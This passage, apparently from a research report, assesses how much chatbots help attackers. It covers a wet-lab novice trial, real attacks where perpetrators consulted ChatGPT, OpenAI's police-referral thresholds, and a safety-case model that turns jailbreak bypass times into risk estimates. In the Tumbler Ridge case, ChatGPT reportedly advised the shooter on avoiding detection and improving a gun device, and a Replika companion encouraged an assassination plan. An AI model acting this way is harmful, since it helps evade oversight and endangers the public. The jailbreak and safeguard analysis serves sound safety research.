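The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The developers had an interest in a reassuring result, but advance registration and blinded assessment of samples left little room for this to affect the main finding.

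### How many days the models saved

The trial is also the most direct measurement so far of how much time models save on physical work. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than the internet-only group, after 33 days instead of 39 (*P* = 0.02). The confidence interval for the difference runs from one day to eleven. Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45.

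The average behind the "six days earlier" figure counts anyone who had not succeeded by about day 53 as having taken 53 days. A group in which more people succeed will therefore have a lower average, even if nobody works faster. A rough calculation from the published success rates suggests that about half of the six days came from additional successes.

The number of days is also a crude measure of effort, because participants worked on several tasks at once and cells take time to grow. The number of attempts is a useful second measure. With models, the median successful participant needed three attempts to grow cells, compared with four without models. For measuring liquids, the median was five attempts with models and eight without.

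None of the other five comparisons of average time showed a significant difference. With six comparisons, the Bonferroni correction that Amazon used in its planning trial would require a *P* value below about 0.008, so the result for growing cells would not be significant. The measure could hardly have detected any time saved on the hardest tasks. So few people completed the core workflow that both groups averaged about 52 of a possible 53 days.

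Models did seem to help people get further before they ran out of time. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

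In the DNA task, people with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

The invented attacker described earlier needed two weeks to plan with a chatbot and 17 weeks to carry out the plan. Saving six days out of 39 is a reduction of about 15 percent. If the same reduction applied to his physical work, he would finish about two and a half weeks sooner, in 16 and a half weeks instead of about 19. One laboratory task is a weak basis for this estimate, and the tasks that few people finished provide no evidence of a similar saving.

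### Why good answers did not become finished work

This is partly because some skills are hard to learn from text. A person growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show someone doing the work.

Hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, though. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Fewer than one in five people succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials and analyzing sequences. A good enough model could have done both of those tasks on a computer.

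The models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and a novice had little chance of noticing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio of the participants' conversations. The analysis also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

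A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had similar problems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that an early version of the setup gave volunteers instructions to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The model in the final version avoided that mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Participants may also have asked poor questions. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Some hardly used the models. People who used them more were not clearly better at growing cells, but this comparison is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

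The two studies seem to support opposite conclusions about how much novices should trust models. On the computer-based tasks, novices might have scored higher by trusting the models more, whereas in the laboratory, trusting a wrong recommendation could waste a week. Relying on a model helps only where it is usually right, and a novice can't easily tell where that is. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

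### What newer models may change

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes similar trials about every six months and argues that adding more models would be fairly easy once a team has recruited participants. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to be public.

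In a repeat of the 2025 trial, more accurate models would eliminate wrong advice but would help less with participants' lack of hands-on practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including on the choice of DNA fragments that defeated many participants. The same trial might therefore show a larger benefit today, especially on the DNA task. This is only indirect evidence, because models also scored well on tests before the 2025 trial and then helped participants less than those scores suggested.

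The newest models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five of them records from 20 real research projects and asked what the scientists should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint. But these were open research problems, which are harder than following an established procedure.

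OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces another test, with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, but everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. Neither test includes a person who has to act on the answer.

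Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a new trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, to predict Active Site's main result. The median prediction was that 12 percent of novices would complete the core workflow without models and 27 percent with them. The virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30 and 40 percent. The experts who estimated the chances of success in the attack-planning trials may have overrated novices in the same way.

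After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7 percent of people with access to models to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect, so that figure could be too low.

### What carries over to simpler crimes

In Active Site's trial, the models had their clearest effect on growing cells, a task that most people could manage without them. This is only one task, but if the same holds elsewhere, a model might save an attacker time on moderately difficult physical work while doing little for the hardest steps. A model would also have little to improve in the physical part of the simplest attacks, which almost anyone could do unaided.

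Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, paid the participants and let them repeat failed attempts as often as necessary. Because participants didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, the trial could have missed some of the help the models could give, as well as some of the difficulty of a real attack.

Failure is much riskier for an attacker than for a volunteer, so a model that prevented one failed attempt might matter more to an attacker than one that saved six days. The same model could also endanger the attacker with a confidently stated mistake, such as the wrong recommendations in the DNA task.

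Researchers could better approximate the physical work these crimes require by timing novices on an unfamiliar but harmless repair or assembly job and counting their failed attempts. Such a trial would probably cost far less than eight weeks in a biology laboratory, so researchers could repeat it more often as models improve.

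## Attackers who consulted chatbots

Unlike the volunteers in the trials, real attackers wanted to hurt people. Police, courts and reporters have recovered some of their conversations with chatbots. Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in how it is interpreted, such as lawyers suing a company or the company defending itself. The table covers five attacks in which the attacker reportedly used a chatbot.

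| Attack | Known chatbot use | Subject of the reported help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | About an hour, days before | Explosives, purchases, anonymity | Police account, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | About 18 months | Weapons, place, time | Lawsuit, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Palm Springs clinic bombing, May 2025 | Timing unclear | Explosives | Criminal complaint |
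| Pirkkala school stabbing, Finland, May 2025 | Timing unclear | Possibly planning | Brief mention by researchers |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada, February 2026 | At least eight months | Weapons, tactics, avoiding detection | Press reports on chat records; OpenAI confirms two accounts |

### An hour of questions in Las Vegas

Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel on New Year's Day 2025, just before the truck exploded. Police said he asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy some of what he needed, and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. Tom's Hardware reported that he asked the questions within a single hour in the days before the explosion. Neither account mentions a jailbreak.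 OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already public on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

The known facts don't support Sheriff Kevin McMahill's claim that the use of AI was a "game changer". Livelsberger had far more relevant training than the novices in the trials. Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, although McMahill thought Livelsberger had planned something worse. Almost a week later, investigators still didn't know what had set off the explosion.

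Livelsberger could probably have found the same answers with a search engine, though it might have taken an afternoon instead of an hour. He also had to buy guns and collect the vehicle, and faster answers would not have sped that up. His notes show that he had considered a target in Arizona instead. The police didn't know when or why he changed his mind, so there is no public evidence on whether ChatGPT influenced his choice.

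### 16,000 interactions before the Florida State shooting

Phoenix Ikner has pleaded not guilty to killing two people and trying to kill others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, is suing Ikner and OpenAI, and their lawyer said that Ikner and ChatGPT "planned this shooting together". The lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT suggested which weapons to use, where to go on campus and when the most people would be at risk, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026).

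He had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over roughly 18 months, according to court records cited in the lawsuit and reported in FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026). That is about 29 a day, which suggests that he used ChatGPT for many things. The total doesn't show when he began to plan an attack or how many of the interactions concerned one.

OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources, and did not encourage illegal activity. The family and the company could both be right about the answers, because a public fact such as the busiest hour in a campus building can also help someone plan a shooting there. CCDH tested for this same failure to connect ordinary questions with earlier warning signs.

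The legal dispute is mainly about what OpenAI should have noticed. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company.

The attack probably did not depend on ChatGPT. The gunman used a handgun on a university campus around lunchtime, which a person could plan without specialist knowledge. FOX 35 noted that it was unclear how much, if at all, the answers had influenced Ikner. His criminal trial, scheduled for October 2026, could make more of the conversations public.

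### Cases with thinner evidence

A man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. A federal complaint accused a second man of supplying material for the bomb and alleged that the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The second man died in custody, so no jury tested the allegations. If they are true, the bomber relied on another person for materials that a chatbot could not have given him.

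The stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, happened the same month. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice write that the attacker may have used AI to plan it. They give no details, so it is unclear from their account whether a chatbot made any difference, though a knife attack requires little technical information.

The suspect in the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in April 2026 allegedly asked ChatGPT, before the students disappeared, how to dispose of a body. An answer might have helped hide the killings but not carry them out.

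A chatbot can also affect an attacker's resolve. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the Replika app. The companion called his purpose wise and told him he would succeed, according to a Middle East Media Research Institute report described in Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals*. None of the messages quoted there contains information useful for an attack, so a test of uplift would count them as no help.

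### Two accounts in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) draws on three sources and material from the shooter's chat history. It reports that she had used her first ChatGPT account to discuss a mass shooting at a famous, real shopping mall, with herself as the attacker. Soon after that account was banned, she opened a second one and told ChatGPT what had happened, saying the scenario had not been real. ChatGPT explained why the company's systems would flag such content and advised her on how to avoid that in future.

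For the next eight months, she used the second account to discuss guns and homemade explosives, fantasize about becoming famous as a killer, and have ChatGPT write stories about mass shootings, including one with a killer called "Jess". Shortly before the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused at first, and she got past those refusals by repeating or rewording her requests, which counts as a jailbreak but took no technical skill.

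In November, Mother Jones published more of the conversations. ChatGPT praised a gun-related device she had made and later advised her how to improve it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed the ban and the second account. It did not respond to the magazine's questions about the contents, and no complete log is public.

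These conversations show how unreliable stated intent can be. On the first account, Van Rootselaar described herself as the attacker, and an automated system detected this. On the second, she disguised the same interest as fiction, and OpenAI found the account only after the attack. She said the mall scenario was not real, which may have been true in June 2025. The published conversations don't establish when she formed a real intention to kill.

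The ban may even have made her harder to detect, because she learned from it that the company had noticed. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measured how a model's answers change when a user gives a different reason for asking. A user who has lost an account learns which reasons to avoid, and in this case the chatbot helped her work out what those were.

No one has proven whether the attack depended on ChatGPT. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT deepened the attacker's fixation and pushed her towards violence. OpenAI denies this. Advice on equipment might have made the attack somewhat more deadly, but she hardly needed a chatbot to find a target, because she attacked her own home and a school in her own town.

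### Why OpenAI did not tell the police

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the first account and passed it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers found that the user had broken the rules, but they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referring her to law enforcement. OpenAI therefore banned the account and did not contact the police.

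Some employees disagreed at the time, and a group of them debated whether to notify law enforcement before company leaders decided against it, Mother Jones (2026) reported in April. One lawsuit alleges that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If that phrase was a category name, the flag doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had found a plan.

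The reviewers were arguably right that an attack was not imminent, since the attack came eight months later and at a different place from the one she had described. But because the rule required imminence, it gave OpenAI no reason to report a person who might be dangerous later. It also left the ban as the main safeguard, and OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users did not find her second account.

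A report in June might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a teenager's alarming scenario about a mall, which she could have said was fiction. They might have closed the case, or they might have spoken to her family or checked the house for guns. They had no chance to do either because the ban came without a report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

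### New reporting rules and a Canadian bill

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

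In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria began "several months ago". So OpenAI may have started to loosen the criteria before the attack without applying the new ones to accounts it had already banned. A government statement quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* said that by late September OpenAI had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's cybercrime center. The statement said it was too early to call these measures sufficient.

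CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, objects that a company's voluntary promises are no substitute for enforceable duties. Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in 2026, would require AI chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill was still before Parliament in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

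The bill's definition of a chatbot covers systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, whether or not the developer designed them to. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the Canadian law firm Osler expects the definition to include general-purpose assistants. But the duties CityNews describes concern a chatbot's output and its response to a crisis, and don't include reporting users to the police. A law with only those duties would leave each company to decide whether to report a user, as OpenAI had to in June 2025.

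Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, alleging that it should have alerted law enforcement. Sharma's party then lost the provincial election, and in November she called on the incoming government to continue the case.

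### Why most threats are false alarms

A rule to report every violent conversation would flood the police, because violent statements are common and attacks are very rare. People write violent things to chatbots because they are angry, curious, writing fiction or testing the system. O'Leary's letter mentions "hundreds of millions" of ChatGPT users, so even unusual behavior involves many people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a service has 500 million users and 1 in 1,000 of them writes something in a year that sounds like a plan for serious violence. That is 500,000 people. If another 20 people write similar things and then carry out an attack, only about 1 in 25,000 of the people who write such things is an attacker.

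A reviewer might correctly report 80 percent of the attackers and wrongly report only 1 percent of the others. Of the reported users, the share who are attackers is

*P*(attacker | reported) = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of attackers among everyone who writes such things, *s* is the share of attackers the reviewer reports, and *f* is the share of other people he reports. With *b* = 0.00004, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01, the answer is about 0.3 percent. The reviewer correctly clears 99 percent of the harmless users, yet more than 99 percent of his reports are false alarms.

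A company can choose a looser or stricter rule, as these invented examples show.

| Rule | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other people reported | Reports per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 19 | 1 | 25,000 | 1,317 |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 5,000 | 314 |
| Strict | 6 | 14 | 100 | 18 |

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 resembled the strict rule, which limits the burden on police and leaves most users alone but misses many attackers. The reviewers had to decide without knowing which of the 500,000 people to look at. After a massacre, everyone knows, so the failure to report looks like an obvious mistake.

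False alarms also do harm. An unexpected police visit can frighten a person in distress, and users who fear one may stop telling a chatbot that they are thinking of hurting somebody, so the chatbot couldn't direct them to help. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm police. He also objects to a private reporting threshold that outsiders can't examine.

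Police can narrow the list of reported users with information the company lacks. Suppose their records show an earlier concern about weapons or violence for half of the attackers but only 2 percent of the other people. Under the middle rule, they could start with 108 people, 8 of them attackers, or about 1 in 14. This is the best argument for reporting some cases that look weak from the transcript alone, but it holds only if the company knows who the user is and police have time to check 5,016 names.

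The example also counts only completed attacks as successes. Some of the other people reported might be planning a lesser assault or be at risk of suicide, and a careful visit could help them. Counting them would make the reports look more worthwhile, but the reports would still include many people who meant nothing by what they wrote.

### Weeks of planning and an hour saved

Chatbots save attackers time mostly on research, which is only part of the work that precedes an attack. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (2018), the FBI examined 63 people who attacked between 2000 and 2013, before modern chatbots. Among those whose timing it could determine, 77 percent spent a week or longer planning, and 46 percent spent a week or longer on preparations such as obtaining weapons. These percentages may be somewhat high, because longer planning leaves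 more evidence for investigators to find.

Suppose an attacker plans for four weeks, including 12 hours of research with a search engine, and a chatbot cuts the research to 2 hours. If he researches for two hours each evening and puts off all other preparation until he finishes, he saves five days out of 28, or 18 percent. If he does the research while waiting for a delivery or deciding whether to go through with the attack, it happens on the same day and he only gains ten free hours.

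Saving a few hours could matter more for the minority of attackers who act within days, because an angry person who needs an afternoon to find what he wants may calm down first. None of the documented cases shows this happening.

The weeks before an attack also give other people a chance to intervene. The FBI found that the shooters had shown an average of four to five concerning behaviors that others could observe. A chatbot that shortened this period would give people less time to notice. But the known conversations lasted eight months in Tumbler Ridge and 18 months in Florida, so there is no sign that the chatbot hurried either attacker. The conversations also created a new way to detect an attack, since OpenAI saw a warning eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

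Apart from speed, these long conversations raise the concern that a user can return every night to a chatbot that answers patiently, writes violent stories on request and responds as if the subject were interesting. The lawsuits allege that this deepened Van Rootselaar's fixation. She may also have been fixated already, with ChatGPT as one of several places where she expressed it. A record of the conversations isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

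### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which it says AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 the tracker contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The announcement doesn't define "operational assistant" or explain how much the AI had to contribute for a case to be included.

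That definition could change the totals considerably. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used AI-enabled smart glasses in preparing and carrying out the attack, according to the Middle East Media Research Institute. If the tracker includes him, his attack accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths. But wearing smart glasses is very different from asking a chatbot for a plan. Deaths "linked to" AI might also still have happened if the attacker had not used it.

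*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a database of plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. They used it to learn about subjects such as explosives and security, to create images of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. GNET cites research indicating that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for attack planning and weapons troubleshooting. These findings are strong evidence that some terrorists are interested in AI, but a group's recommendation doesn't show that its members benefited.

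The number of cases would probably rise even if chatbots gave attackers no advantage. Suppose there were 400 plots over several years and a quarter of the plotters asked a chatbot about their plans, as they would once have asked a search engine. The tracker could then record 100 cases with no additional attacks. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare plotters who used AI with similar plotters who did not, and see how many in each group carried out an attack. The tracker includes only plotters who used AI, and it misses cases where investigators don't find or publicize the conversations.

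### Efficiency or transformation

Some terrorism scholars argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They accept that it speeds up research and propaganda, but terrorists could already study targets and methods online, and they tend to choose cheap, simple and reliable tools. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and later of devastating cyberattacks, but terrorists turned to knives and vehicles. These scholars also worry that attention to imagined AI attacks diverts money and time from protecting against ordinary ones.

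*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly concludes that AI's effect on terrorism is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The five attacks fit this view, since the attackers used guns, a knife or crude explosives, and there is no public evidence that any of them needed a chatbot to do so.

Attackers' preference for cheap, simple tools could also lead them to stripped models, which are free, easy to use and, as Tech Against Terrorism points out, impossible to monitor when terrorists run them offline. OpenAI was able to detect Van Rootselaar's first account because she used a commercial service. An attacker who used a stripped model instead would be harder to stop, even if its advice was no better than a search engine's.

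Making attackers more efficient can also lead to more deaths, even if their attacks look the same as before. Broekaert and Clarke report that AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning, but that small gains can add up to large effects. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously plan an attack and 10 percent carry it out. If chatbots raised that to 11 percent, there would be ten more attacks a year. Each would resemble attacks from before chatbots, and an investigator studying them one by one couldn't tell which ten AI had made possible.

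## What hours of bypass effort say about risk

The number of hours it takes to defeat a safeguard doesn't by itself show how many attacks the safeguard prevents, though seven hours is better than ten minutes. Clymer and colleagues published a paper with a method for estimating this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer times testers as they try to get past the safeguards, then enters the results into a calculation called an uplift model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the paper, describes the uplift model as the link between safeguard tests and estimates of overall risk.

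### The inputs and the formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| *D* | Average harm from a successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time people persist varies from person to person | Expert judgment |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the model | Expert judgment |
| *p*₁(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the model and no safeguards | Expert judgment, using tests of the model's abilities |
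| *Q* | Harmful requests a person makes per hour when nothing blocks him | Expert judgment, using the same tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent getting *r* requests past the safeguards | Timed tests with a red team |

Only *E*(*r*) comes from timing people as they try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the model to answer as many as they can. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). The scores give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

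The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Multiplying the share of people who persist for each length of time by their chance of success, then adding up the results, gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying that average by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that number by the average harm per success gives the expected harm.

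The developer calculates *R* once with *p*₀, for a world without the model, and once with *p*₂, the chance of success with the safeguarded model. The uplift is the second result minus the first. (The paper's formula for the world without the model mistakenly prints *p*₁.)

To get *p*₂, the developer moves each point on the *p*₁ curve to a later time:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

For example, a person who makes two requests an hour needs ten hours to make 20. If getting those 20 past the safeguards takes another 12 hours, his chance of success after 22 hours is what it would have been after ten hours without safeguards.

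### One hour of safeguards, then twelve

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 1,000 people start working on an attack. Of these, 600 give up after 10 hours of work, 300 after 40 hours and 100 after 200 hours. Each hour of work adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of success without the model and 0.1 points with it. The safeguards take up a fixed amount of each person's time at the start, during which they make no progress. The table shows the expected number of successes.

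| People | Hours before giving up | No model | Model, no safeguards | One hour of safeguards | Twelve hours of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 300 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 19.9 | 18.8 |
| **Total** | | 19 | 38 | 37 | 27.2 |
| **Uplift** | | – | 19 | 18 | 8.2 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 19 successes a year. Safeguards that take one hour to bypass prevent one of them, and safeguards that take 12 hours prevent 10.8. More than half of these would have come from the 600 people who give up soonest. The 100 most persistent people lose only 1.2 successes, because 12 hours is a small part of the 200 hours they are willing to spend.

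The zero in the last column depends on Clymer and colleagues' doubtful assumption that people make the same requests in the same order however long the safeguards delay them. Under this assumption, the 600 waste all ten hours on the safeguards and do worse than they would have without the model. If they had used a search engine from the start, they would have had three successes, and the uplift would be 11.2.

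How long each group is willing to spend has the largest effect on the answer. The next table halves or doubles that time and keeps everything else the same.

| Hours before giving up | Uplift, no safeguards | Uplift, one hour | Uplift, twelve hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 20 and 100 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 10, 40 and 200 | 19 | 18 | 8.2 |
| 20, 80 and 400 | 38 | 37 | 26 |

When safeguards take twelve hours to bypass, doubling everyone's persistence roughly triples the uplift, and halving their persistence reduces the uplift by about four-fifths. Doubling the number of people would only double every figure, so the safeguards would still prevent the same share of the added successes.

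The effect of the 12-hour delay also depends on whether people face it once or repeatedly. The safety case counts only attempts that take more than two weeks, or 80 hours at 40 hours a week, so a single 12-hour delay would take up at most 15 percent of the time spent on any attempt. A developer who keeps fixing jailbreaks can impose the delay again. If the jailbreak in the first example stopped working after every 40 hours of use, the 100 most persistent people would have 152 productive hours instead of 188, and the uplift would fall from 8.2 to 4.6.

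### How long the UK institute's experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute has timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks.

| System | Published | Subject of the requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | December 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months after the first | December 2025 | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
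| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Hacking | Often "within hours" |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's system card for that model. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also gives a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

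GPT-5.6 Sol went through several rounds of testing and repair. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find similar ones with further testing.

No later timing from the institute appears to be public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then worked to block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. A failed search sets only a lower limit on the time needed to find a jailbreak, and that limit depends on how long and how well the testers looked.

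The table does not show a steady trend, because the first two systems faced requests about biology and the last two faced requests about hacking. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, his talk about the team. He cites a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to the work companies put into particular safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable.

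The table has no times for shootings or ordinary bombings. If developers defend those subjects as lightly as the ones in Davies's example, the delay in the calculation could be ten minutes instead of several hours. In the worked example, a ten-minute delay would prevent about one success every six years.

There is some evidence that defenses against requests about violence have since improved. OpenAI tested its models, without the additional screening used in its products, on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 48.3 percent of those about severe violence, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.3 percent. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had the attempts written to defeat earlier models. The test also doesn't measure how many hours someone who could adapt their approach would need to bypass the defenses.

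### From an expert's hours to a novice's

The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the one that took over seven hours. Its testers are specialists, and they often have information an ordinary user lacks. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policies, and immediately see how the classifiers labeled each request. In earlier work with the institute, OpenAI also switched off some of its protections and enforcement so that testers could examine parts of the system separately.

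The safety case deliberately uses skilled testers. If they are better than the average novice at getting past safeguards, the calculation should overestimate the risk, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

But a novice may not have to develop a jailbreak. The tester who needed only ten minutes used a weakness that was already public. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key" because anyone who has it can unlock a whole category of requests. In the worked example, if somebody publishes a jailbreak that took 12 hours to develop, and everyone else needs only ten minutes to find and use it, the uplift rises from 8.2 to 18.8, almost as high as with no safeguards. The relevant time is then how long the first person willing to share a jailbreak takes to find one.

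Developers can respond to a jailbreak by finding and blocking it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and the yearly risk took three months to rise above their limit. They therefore considered a response within one month fast enough. But the three-month result depends on their example numbers, which include attempts that take a long time. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Some shooters in the FBI's study planned for less than a week.

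FAR.AI tested combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, so its results are closer to what a novice could do with public material. It measured cost instead of time, for requests that included explosives, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. But the UK institute's experts repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can resist a systematic search based on public techniques and still fail against specialists with inside information.

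An attacker can also switch to whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so a new model's estimated uplift depends on which other models are assumed to be available. Suppose attackers already have an equally capable rival whose safeguards take one hour to bypass. In the example, people using that rival achieve 37 successes a year. A new model whose safeguards take twelve hours to bypass would add none if they kept using the rival. Its developer could correctly report zero uplift even though chatbots as a whole had nearly doubled the number of successes.

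### What bans and monitoring add

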